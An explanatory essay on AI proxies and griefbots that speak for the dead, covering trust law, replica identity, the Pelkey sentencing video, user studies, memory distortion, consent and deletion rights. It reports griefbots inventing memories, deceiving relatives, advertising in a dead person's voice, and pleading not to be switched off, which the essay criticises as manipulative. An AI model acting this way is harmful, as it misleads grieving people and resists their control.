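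The law also limits how long the dead can control property. The traditional rule against perpetuities roughly requires that the ownership of a gift be settled no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. Many American states have relaxed or abolished the rule. Charitable trusts can generally last forever, so their purposes are more likely to become outdated.

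Under the cy-près doctrine, named from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", a court can redirect money left for a charitable purpose to a similar one if the original becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal. Traditionally, the court must also find that the donor had a general charitable intention and didn't care only about the scheme that failed. Otherwise the money usually goes back to the donor's estate.

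The abolitionist Francis Jackson left money for the campaign against slavery, which the United States abolished after his death. In 1867 Massachusetts's highest court therefore let the money support the education of people who had been enslaved. But a court won't usually redirect a gift just because the money could do more good elsewhere. In 1986 a California judge refused to let a foundation spend Beryl Buck's bequest outside Marin County, even though the county was among the richest in the country.

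So for Marta, a merger with a zoo wouldn't automatically free the money for a better sanctuary. If the sanctuary closed, the result could depend on whether her will mentioned "old farm animals" or only named the sanctuary. When she wrote the will, a proxy could ask which of these she cared about and suggest a second choice and an end date, so that her instruction would not run indefinitely.

The comparison with cy-près has limits, partly because a court acts only when someone brings it a case. The people affected can object, and the judge has to give reasons. A proxy that searched for the nearest purpose every month could move the money repeatedly without anyone learning why. It might also switch whenever it found a slightly better charity, which the Buck decision would not allow. But a court case over Marta's $4,080 could cost more than the trust holds. The proxy could sensibly stop the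 payment instead, show her brother the relevant records and let him decide, with legal advice if the will doesn't give him that power.

The law could also take for granted that living people would have to carry out a will, and that they could ignore a wish no court would enforce. Software weakens that limit. Suppose Marta had told her proxy to remind her brother every Christmas that she didn't want him to sell their parents' house. The reminder has no legal force, but the proxy could send it for 40 years. It should deliver the message once, if he wants to hear it, and not bring it up again.

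### Freezing the model or letting it learn

If the provider keeps Marta's preference model, it has to decide whether to freeze the model as it was when she died. A frozen model contains only views with some basis in her life, but it becomes less useful every year. Ten years later, it might recommend the sanctuary because it has no record of a cruelty scandal there, or repeat an opinion that Marta would have dropped.

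The best argument for letting Marta's proxy keep learning after her death is that she might have changed her moral views if she had lived another 20 years. Many people who lived through a change in public morals came to reject what they used to believe. An updated model could, in principle, predict her later views more accurately than a frozen one, which would go on attributing the old views to her.

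But it is hard to say what the model would be predicting. Marta could have spent those years with the friend who wanted her money, or in a village with no other vegetarians, and ended up with different views in each case. The model would have to choose one of these imaginary lives. Even if it chose the most likely one, the resulting opinion would be one she never held, reached through reasoning she took no part in.

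Marta couldn't correct a model that kept learning after her death, so small errors could build up, just as they could if it kept learning after she lost capacity. If each yearly update had a 5% chance of making a correct entry wrong, and later updates never corrected the error, the entry would have a 36% chance of still being correct after 20 years.

The provider can avoid much of this by separating facts about the world from claims about Marta. The proxy can learn that the sanctuary has merged with a zoo without revising her opinion of zoos. If her brother finds a letter in which she praised that zoo, the proxy should add it to the record of her views, with its date and source, because it is new evidence of what she thought while alive. The proxy should not add to that record that most animal lovers have come to approve of zoos since she died.

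A frozen record of her wishes, used with current facts, therefore seems the better default. It won't answer every new question, and it shouldn't be treated as if it could. It should also be used less as the instructions it supports run out. In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) report a proposal by John Danaher and Sven Nyholm that the dead should have less say over time in how others use their likeness and personality, much as copyright expires. After the sanctuary's last payment, Marta's brother would have little reason to keep the model for making decisions, though the family might want to keep her letters.

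### Whether a replica could continue the person

All this assumes that Marta is gone. If a digital replica could continue her, its new opinions might be her own, and it could correct its own record. Freezing it would then be like forbidding her to change her mind.

Karpus and Strasser explore this possibility using Parfit's theory that a person continues through psychological connections. Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because the psychological connections would all remain. If the machine made more and more errors, those connections would weaken gradually, with no exact point at which the traveller stopped being the same person.

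On this view, a replica that preserved everything about Marta's psychology would continue her almost completely. Nobody can build one. Karpus and Strasser therefore also consider a "zombie" replica, which uses information about a person to act as she would but has no conscious experience. Whether it could continue any part of her depends on a premise they leave open:

- If psychological connection requires consciousness, the replica doesn't continue her at all, though it might pass some of her beliefs on to living people.
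- If it doesn't, the replica could carry on what they call a "sliver" of her personhood, which might be far too little to make it Marta.

The philosopher Patrick Stokes instead thinks that a dead person might persist in such a replica as a person, meaning a recognisable character, but not as a self that can look forward to anything. Others think a replica could continue someone only if it formed its own beliefs and intentions. Karpus and Strasser admit that their conclusions may sound absurd, since by the same reasoning a book could extend a small part of its author into its readers. One could accept this implication or take it as a sign that their theory is wrong.

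An AI system could learn someone's style and arguments well enough to imitate them convincingly without continuing anything that mattered to that person. Strasser and colleagues trained a version of the language model GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even experts had difficulty telling its answers to philosophical questions from his, and people without philosophical training did no better than chance. Dennett regarded such replicas as counterfeits.

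Marta's proxy has even less claim to be her. It has records of her shopping, letters and medical wishes, but it may lack most of her memories. If the provider ran two copies and they disagreed about the zoo, both would have the same claim to be Marta, but her brother could not follow both. So even if the proxy partly continued her, that would not settle which copy, if either, should control the trust. With any proxy that companies can build now, the principal is still dead, and Marta's brother has to decide.

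People can settle some of these matters in advance. In *From bones to bytes*, Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025) find that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act gives rights to the dead. They propose advance directives for data, trustees to carry them out, and a right to have one's digital twin either continued or erased. A directive to erase the twin is easier to honour than one to continue it, because nobody has to decide who the twin is. Dennett had agreed with the researchers who made his replica that it would not outlive him, and they deleted it when he died in 2024.

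## AI systems that speak as the dead

A griefbot, which some researchers call a deadbot, is an AI system that simulates conversation with a particular dead person. If Marta's brother wanted to talk to her again, he could make one by describing to an ordinary chatbot how she spoke and what she called him, then telling it to reply as Marta.

He could make it more convincing by uploading her letters for the software to search before each reply, or by fine-tuning a model on them. He could also add her voice with a few recordings. Whichever method he chooses, Marta will not have written most of the sentences he reads or hears.

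In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) describe how 26 people in China made and used AI systems that speak as the dead. Seventeen used Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, alone or with other products. They typed in favourite memories and turns of phrase, left out family secrets, and corrected replies that sounded wrong. One woman told her system, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

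Marta corrected her proxy herself, but her brother can only correct a griefbot of her to match his own memory of her or the sister he would have liked to have. A proxy that signs contracts or makes payments needs authority because it can leave someone owing money. A griefbot that only talks to her brother makes no contracts, but its mistakes affect what he believes about her and how he grieves.

### Generative ghosts

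That difference disappears if a griefbot can also use accounts and tools. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) uses its title phrase for AI agents that represent a dead person, produce new material in character and may carry out tasks. Such a ghost could, if asked, give an opinion on an election held after the person's death.

Morris and Brubaker first distinguish AI ghosts by who made them. A person makes a first-party ghost of herself, perhaps while planning for her death. Relatives, employers, an estate or strangers can make a third-party ghost of her, with or without permission in her will.

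A ghost can start before or after the person's death. Morris and Brubaker think that if it starts as a clone of a living person, as Marta's proxy did when it answered her letters, designers should plan for that person's death and change what the clone can do afterwards.

"Generative Ghosts" uses "reincarnation" for an AI ghost that speaks as the dead person ("I miss you") and "representation" for one that speaks about the person ("Marta often talked about you"). The paper suggests that reincarnation is probably riskier when the ghost is of a user's close relative than when it is of a historical figure such as Abraham Lincoln. Designers also have to decide how many versions of a person to allow, whether to give a ghost a body, and whether it keeps changing after the death.

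They suggest that ghosts might earn money for descendants by writing in a dead author's style, or help settle a dispute over a will. They also ask whether a ghost could help manage a trust, which is her brother's job in Marta's case.

### Systems people make before they die

Consent is clearest when the dead person made the system herself. HereAfter, a commercial app, interviews its customers so that relatives can later ask questions and hear recorded answers. Another service, Re;memory, builds a virtual likeness from a seven-hour session of filming and interviews.

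Consent to one use doesn't cover every other use. Marta might happily record stories about her childhood for her brother without wanting a machine to tell him, in her voice, what she thinks of his new girlfriend. The recordings contain only what she chose to say, but a system that generates new answers could comment on people she never met.

Even when the dead person consented to the system, the people who receive it may not have agreed to it or want it. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine Henry, who secretly pays for a 20-year subscription to a griefbot of himself for his two adult children. One of them ignores it and gets a stream of messages from it. The other talks to it, finds this exhausting and wants it to stop, but suspending it would break the contract their father signed.

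Morris and Brubaker describe a worse possibility, in which an abusive husband builds a ghost to keep insulting his family after he dies. They suggest an emergency override for such cases. Under the stopping rule proposed earlier for proxies, any recipient should be able to silence a ghost at once, whatever its maker wanted.

### Systems the bereaved make

When Eugenia Kuyda's best friend, Roman, died in an accident, she trained a neural network on text messages he had sent her. The bot was open to the public, and his friends and relatives reacted to it differently. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a chatbot, "Fredbot", from the papers of his dead father, Fred. It answers the family's questions only with exact quotations. Neither Roman nor Fred had agreed to be made into a chatbot, but Fredbot can't give Fred a new opinion. It works much like the search tool Marchegiani proposed for medical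 decisions.

A griefbot can also deceive someone who doesn't know what it is. Morris and Brubaker cite a report about Super Brain, a Chinese company whose replicas of dead people can make video calls. Some customers reportedly use them to hide a death from an elderly relative. The family may mean to be kind, but the relative hasn't agreed to talk to a machine and loses the chance to mourn.

A company can also use a griefbot to serve its own interests. In another of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's scenarios, a woman called Bianca uses a free trial to recreate her grandmother. When the trial ends, the griefbot starts recommending a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice. The advertiser benefits from the trust her grandmother earned through decades of love and cooking.

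### The Pelkey case

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's sister Stacey Wales played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court in words she had written. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the likeness said it was an AI version of Pelkey, but also called the video "a true representation" of who he was. It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness.

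Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video and felt that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" was genuine. He then gave Horcasitas ten and a half years, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

*'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports that Wales tried to keep her own feelings out of the script. She wanted the maximum sentence but didn't have the avatar ask for it. She also didn't have it forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother would have. The judge heard forgiveness anyway, attributing to Pelkey a decision that Wales had deliberately left out.

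On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas hadn't objected at the hearing, so the judges looked only for fundamental error. The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had kept to the spirit of a statement he had written. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos shown at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

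The judges answered that the video came from the sister's imagination and removed the distinction between what a family believes and what the victim thought. "No disclaimer could cure that error," they wrote. They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video.

In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales says she is prepared to read the same words aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge. He already knows the words, but if she reads them, he will hear them as a sister's belief about her brother. Marta's brother similarly told her doctors what he thought she would choose. He would have misled them if he had played an AI-generated video of her refusing the tube.

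The video could also omit facts, and no one could question the speaker about them. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*, Horcasitas's lawyer pointed to testimony that Pelkey had got out of his car and challenged Horcasitas to a fight. Families always choose what to include in a tribute, but this video made the family's choices look like Pelkey's own.

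It is unclear how much the video affected the sentence. Bot Mutiny quotes the court's view that it certainly "played a role", but the record doesn't show exactly how. Lang gave a longer sentence than the prosecution asked for, though a judge moved by forgiveness might have been expected to give a shorter one. Ten other people also spoke for Pelkey, so Lang could well impose the same term again. The ruling rests on the unfairness of using the video, regardless of how much it affected the sentence.

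### Meta's patent

In December 2025 the US patent office granted Meta a patent on using a language model to simulate a social media user who is absent, for example because they are taking a long break or have died. The model would learn from the user's past posts, comments and likes, and could then react to other people's posts or answer their messages. The patent also mentions simulated audio and video calls. After Business Insider reported on it in February 2026, a Meta spokesperson said the company had no plans to go ahead with this example.

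A patent doesn't oblige a company to build anything, but this design is worth considering because it treats a user's holiday and her death the same way. A user who comes back from a break can read what the software said, delete it and apologise. After her death, nobody else can do this with the same authority, and friends who see a new comment from her may not know she has died. They would be talking to a simulation that none of them had chosen, on a platform that profits from their replies.

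### What users say about griefbots

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines how it feels when an AI ghost speaks as the dead person rather than about them. The 16 participants, aged 22 to 50, had each lost a relative or friend. They talked to each kind of ghost for about 20 minutes, in random order, and then discussed both in an interview. A researcher typed their messages into GPT-4, checked its replies and pasted them into the chat, so each answer took 60 to 90 seconds.

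Most participants preferred the ghost that spoke in the first person. One woman said it gave her the closure she had needed. Another thanked her "grandmother" for keeping a childhood promise to visit after death. But one found this version almost too real and preferred the third-person ghost because it felt less like impersonation.

Participants often ignored the researchers' distinction. Some addressed the third-person ghost as "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as a representative, but no one treated the first-person ghost as a representative. Having a griefbot speak about the dead person rather than as them may therefore offer less protection than its designers hope, though some people found the distance helpful.

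They also judged the ghosts more by tone than by facts. One man lost interest after one greeting that his stepfather would never have used, even though the ghost had the stepfather's background right. Others asked about things they had never known or no longer remembered, so they could not check the answers. People who judge a griefbot by its tone will notice an out-of-place word like "champ" but may accept an invented story that sounds right.

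Several participants worried that they would come to depend on the ghost, or more often that someone else would. One feared that her brother would never stop asking the ghost why someone they had lost had done what she did. Manning and colleagues can't show whether people would become dependent, because everyone used the ghosts only once, with a researcher present.

The users in Li and Lan's study had more experience with griefbots. All had used one for at least a month, and half for seven months or more. In interviews of 40 minutes to an hour, most described some relief. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She knew the AI grandmother's forgiveness wasn't real, but it made her feel much better. Another turned to her griefbot after a friend told her to move on.

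Users' memories of the dead also changed. Some became more vivid as the chatbot repeatedly brought up what the user had typed in. One woman said that she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. A man excused his griefbot's lapses because his uncle had been old and it was normal for him to forget.

In the most troubling example, a 29-year-old woman showed an old photograph to an AI version of her dead grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had wrapped her own scarf around her grandmother's neck. The woman couldn't remember this, and asked the interviewers whether she had forgotten a real event or the software had invented one.

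Neither study had a comparison group or measured grief over time, so neither can show that griefbots help people recover or prevent them from recovering. Li and Lan recruited participants on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, and anyone who had tried a griefbot for a day and hated it was ineligible. The studies do show that griefbots comfort some people, but mostly people who chose to keep using them. Their evidence of dependence consists largely of fears about the future.

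### How a griefbot can distort memory

The philosopher Helena Ward gives the scarf problem a name in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, published in November 2026. By mnemonic distortion she means that false material from a simulation becomes part of someone's memory of the dead person. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out her argument, which goes roughly like this:

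1. Some of a griefbot's replies repeat what the person said, some extend her views, and some are inventions.
2. All of them come in the same voice, so a listener can't tell which are which.
3. The parts he recognises make him more inclined to believe the parts he doesn't.
4. He absorbs some of the inventions, and they change or crowd out what he remembered.

Ward compares this to a biography of an author the reader knows well. Most of it is familiar and correct, so the reader believes the rest, and nothing marks the invented passages. Grief makes checking harder, and people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are.

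A griefbot gives Marta's brother a claim in her voice that he didn't make up and can't trace to a source, and only Marta could have confirmed it. Ward accepts the objection that memory was never a faithful record. Her brother already imagines what she would say, and a cousin's story about her may be half invented. But her brother knows when he is imagining, and he can ask the cousin where the story came from.

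Ward argues that the system makes new claims about Marta even if the user wants to feel close to her, not to learn facts. If the user asks "Marta" about the morning's news, he comes away with a belief about what she would have thought, which he wouldn't get from looking at a photograph of her.

An experiment on witnesses supports part of the argument. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions, some of them misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as a control group. Those memories were of a stranger's crime, and the experimenters meant to mislead. False memories of a beloved grandmother might form more easily, because the listener wants the story to be true, or less easily, because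 he knew her for 30 years.

Ward thinks the risk depends on design. A griefbot could show whether each reply quotes a letter, draws a conclusion from one or has no source. Users may ignore such labels, as many did with the third-person ghosts. A link to a dated letter would still help, because Marta's brother could check it a week later, when he is less upset. If he wants only what she really said, a system like Fredbot avoids the problem.

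### Whose consent a griefbot needs

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish the data donor, whose records go into the system, from the data recipient, who holds those records after the donor dies, and the service interactant, who talks to the system. One person can be both recipient and interactant. They argue for mutual consent, which requires both the donor and the interactant to agree. They would also require companies to be open about the risks and restrict griefbots to adults; the youngest person Li and Lan interviewed was 17.

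The dead person's refusal seems to matter most to the public. For *Digital Cloning of the Dead*, Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 American adults about a young woman killed in an accident, whose family and friends were considering recreating her with AI. When respondents read that she had agreed to it in life, 58% found it acceptable, compared with 3% when they read that she had refused.

Most people die without having said whether they would consent to a griefbot. A strict consent rule would forbid one in those cases, and would have stopped most of the people in Li and Lan's study. One argument for an exception is that mourners already talk at gravesides and write to the dead, and Morris and Brubaker note that researchers generally regard this as part of healthy grieving. The theory of continuing bonds holds that mourners can keep a relationship with the dead while accepting the loss. In some cultures,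 speaking with ancestors is ordinary. If a private conversation with a machine comforts Marta's brother and she never objected, forbidding it would certainly deprive him of that comfort to protect a wish she may not have had.

A mourner who speaks at a graveside has to imagine the reply, but a griefbot supplies one. Nobody yet knows how this affects grief over several years. In *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* (2022), Nora Freya Lindemann puts the mourner's wellbeing first. She argues that companies should have to treat these systems as medical devices for people with prolonged grief, which would require evidence that they work and professional supervision. Her approach treats mourners' needs as a reason to restrict griefbots as well as to allow them. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because anyone can type a description of a dead person into a general chatbot such as Doubao.

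The exception covers Marta's brother talking to his own griefbot of her. It doesn't cover publishing the griefbot, since he doesn't need an audience to be comforted, or using it to influence a court, a bank or a relative who thinks she is alive. If she had told him never to talk to a griefbot of her, his need for comfort would have to outweigh her explicit refusal, and he could still find comfort in her letters and photographs.

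The griefbot should also wait for him to start a conversation. A message from "Marta" on a bad evening could draw him back to it when he is trying to go out with friends. Morris and Brubaker suggest that ghosts might respond only when a living person contacts them, and Henry's son or daughter would probably agree.

### Deleting or retiring a griefbot

A refusal has little force if others can keep the data and build the griefbot later. In *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, the law professor Victoria Haneman proposes giving a dead person's representatives the right to delete that person's data within 12 months of the death. The time limit would preserve any remaining data for historians and later relatives, but it would also require the representatives to act during the worst year of grief. Cunneen and colleagues' proposal would let people decide before they die.

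A right to delete Marta's data might not cover the griefbot her brother built by describing her. The descriptions are his own memories, and few people would want a law that made him erase them. The right works better against a company that holds her messages or has trained a model on them. In that case, it should cover the trained model and the cloned voice as well as the original files. Otherwise, the company could delete her messages and keep selling a chatbot that talks like her.

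Deletion can hurt the living too. Morris and Brubaker use the term "second death" for the grief people feel when a digital trace of someone disappears. A bankrupt company could cause this grief for thousands of families at once. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want companies to plan how they will retire griefbots with dignity, perhaps with some kind of digital funeral. A decent procedure might give Marta's brother a month's notice, let him save the real letters and recordings, and end the service without a scripted goodbye in her voice. It would be manipulative for the griefbot to plead with him, as Marta, not to switch it off.

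Relatives may disagree about whether to end Marta's griefbot. If her brother depends on it and her cousin finds it distressing, the cousin can reasonably ask him to keep it away from her and from the public. She has a weaker claim to have it deleted if he uses it alone. That claim would be stronger if Marta had refused the griefbot in writing, because the cousin would then be asking him to respect Marta's wishes rather than her own.

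### What the law covers

Laws on copying a dead person's voice or likeness mostly protect commercial value. The table compares several jurisdictions.

| Place | Whom the law protects | How long after death | Whether it covers private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at or because of their death | 70 years | No. It covers advertising, products, and replicas in films and recordings |
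| New York | Performers and others with commercially valuable likenesses who lived in the state when they died | 40 years | No |
| Tennessee | Everyone | 10 years, and longer if the heirs keep using the rights commercially | Generally no, but it can reach companies whose tools mainly make unauthorised copies |
| Germany | Everyone, with relatives deciding about pictures | 10 years for pictures, while protection of the person's dignity fades over time | Generally no. The picture rule covers distribution and public display |
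| China | Everyone, through the spouse, children and parents, or other close relatives if there are none | No fixed term, but it needs a living close relative | Possibly, if the use harms the dead person's likeness, reputation or privacy |
| England | Nobody, since there is no general right in a person's image | Not applicable | No |

California's rule on digital replicas, which took effect in 2025, would help the family of a famous comedian whose voice was used in an unauthorised special, but it would probably not help Marta, whose likeness had no commercial value. Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives ordinary people more protection, but it mainly covers copies released to the public. In 2025 Denmark's government proposed protecting everyone against realistic digital imitations for 50 years after death, but again only when someone makes the imitation public.

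There are good reasons to leave private use of griefbots alone. A law against it would be hard to enforce without inspecting people's conversations, and the person most at risk is often the one who chose to use the griefbot. But private use can still cause harm, such as when an elderly relative takes a video call at home from an AI version of a dead son.

Other rules protect the person talking to the AI. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't specifically require the system to tell them that the person it imitates has died. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would ban services from simulating an elderly user's relatives. This would stop deceptive video calls, but it would also prevent an elderly widow from choosing to talk to a simulation of her husband.

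Rights to delete a dead person's data vary by country. The EU's data protection regulation leaves rules on dead people's data to member states. French law lets people leave instructions on whether companies should keep, delete or share their data after they die. In China, close relatives can ask for deletion for their own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise before dying.

Marta may have more control through copyright, which generally lasts 70 years after the author's death in the United States and Europe. Her brother owns the letters she sent him, but the copyright in their text is part of her estate. She could leave it to someone she trusts to refuse permission for a griefbot. This might deter a company from training one on her letters, although courts are still deciding when such training needs permission. Copyright wouldn't stop her brother from describing her to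 a chatbot. If she objects to that, she should tell him.
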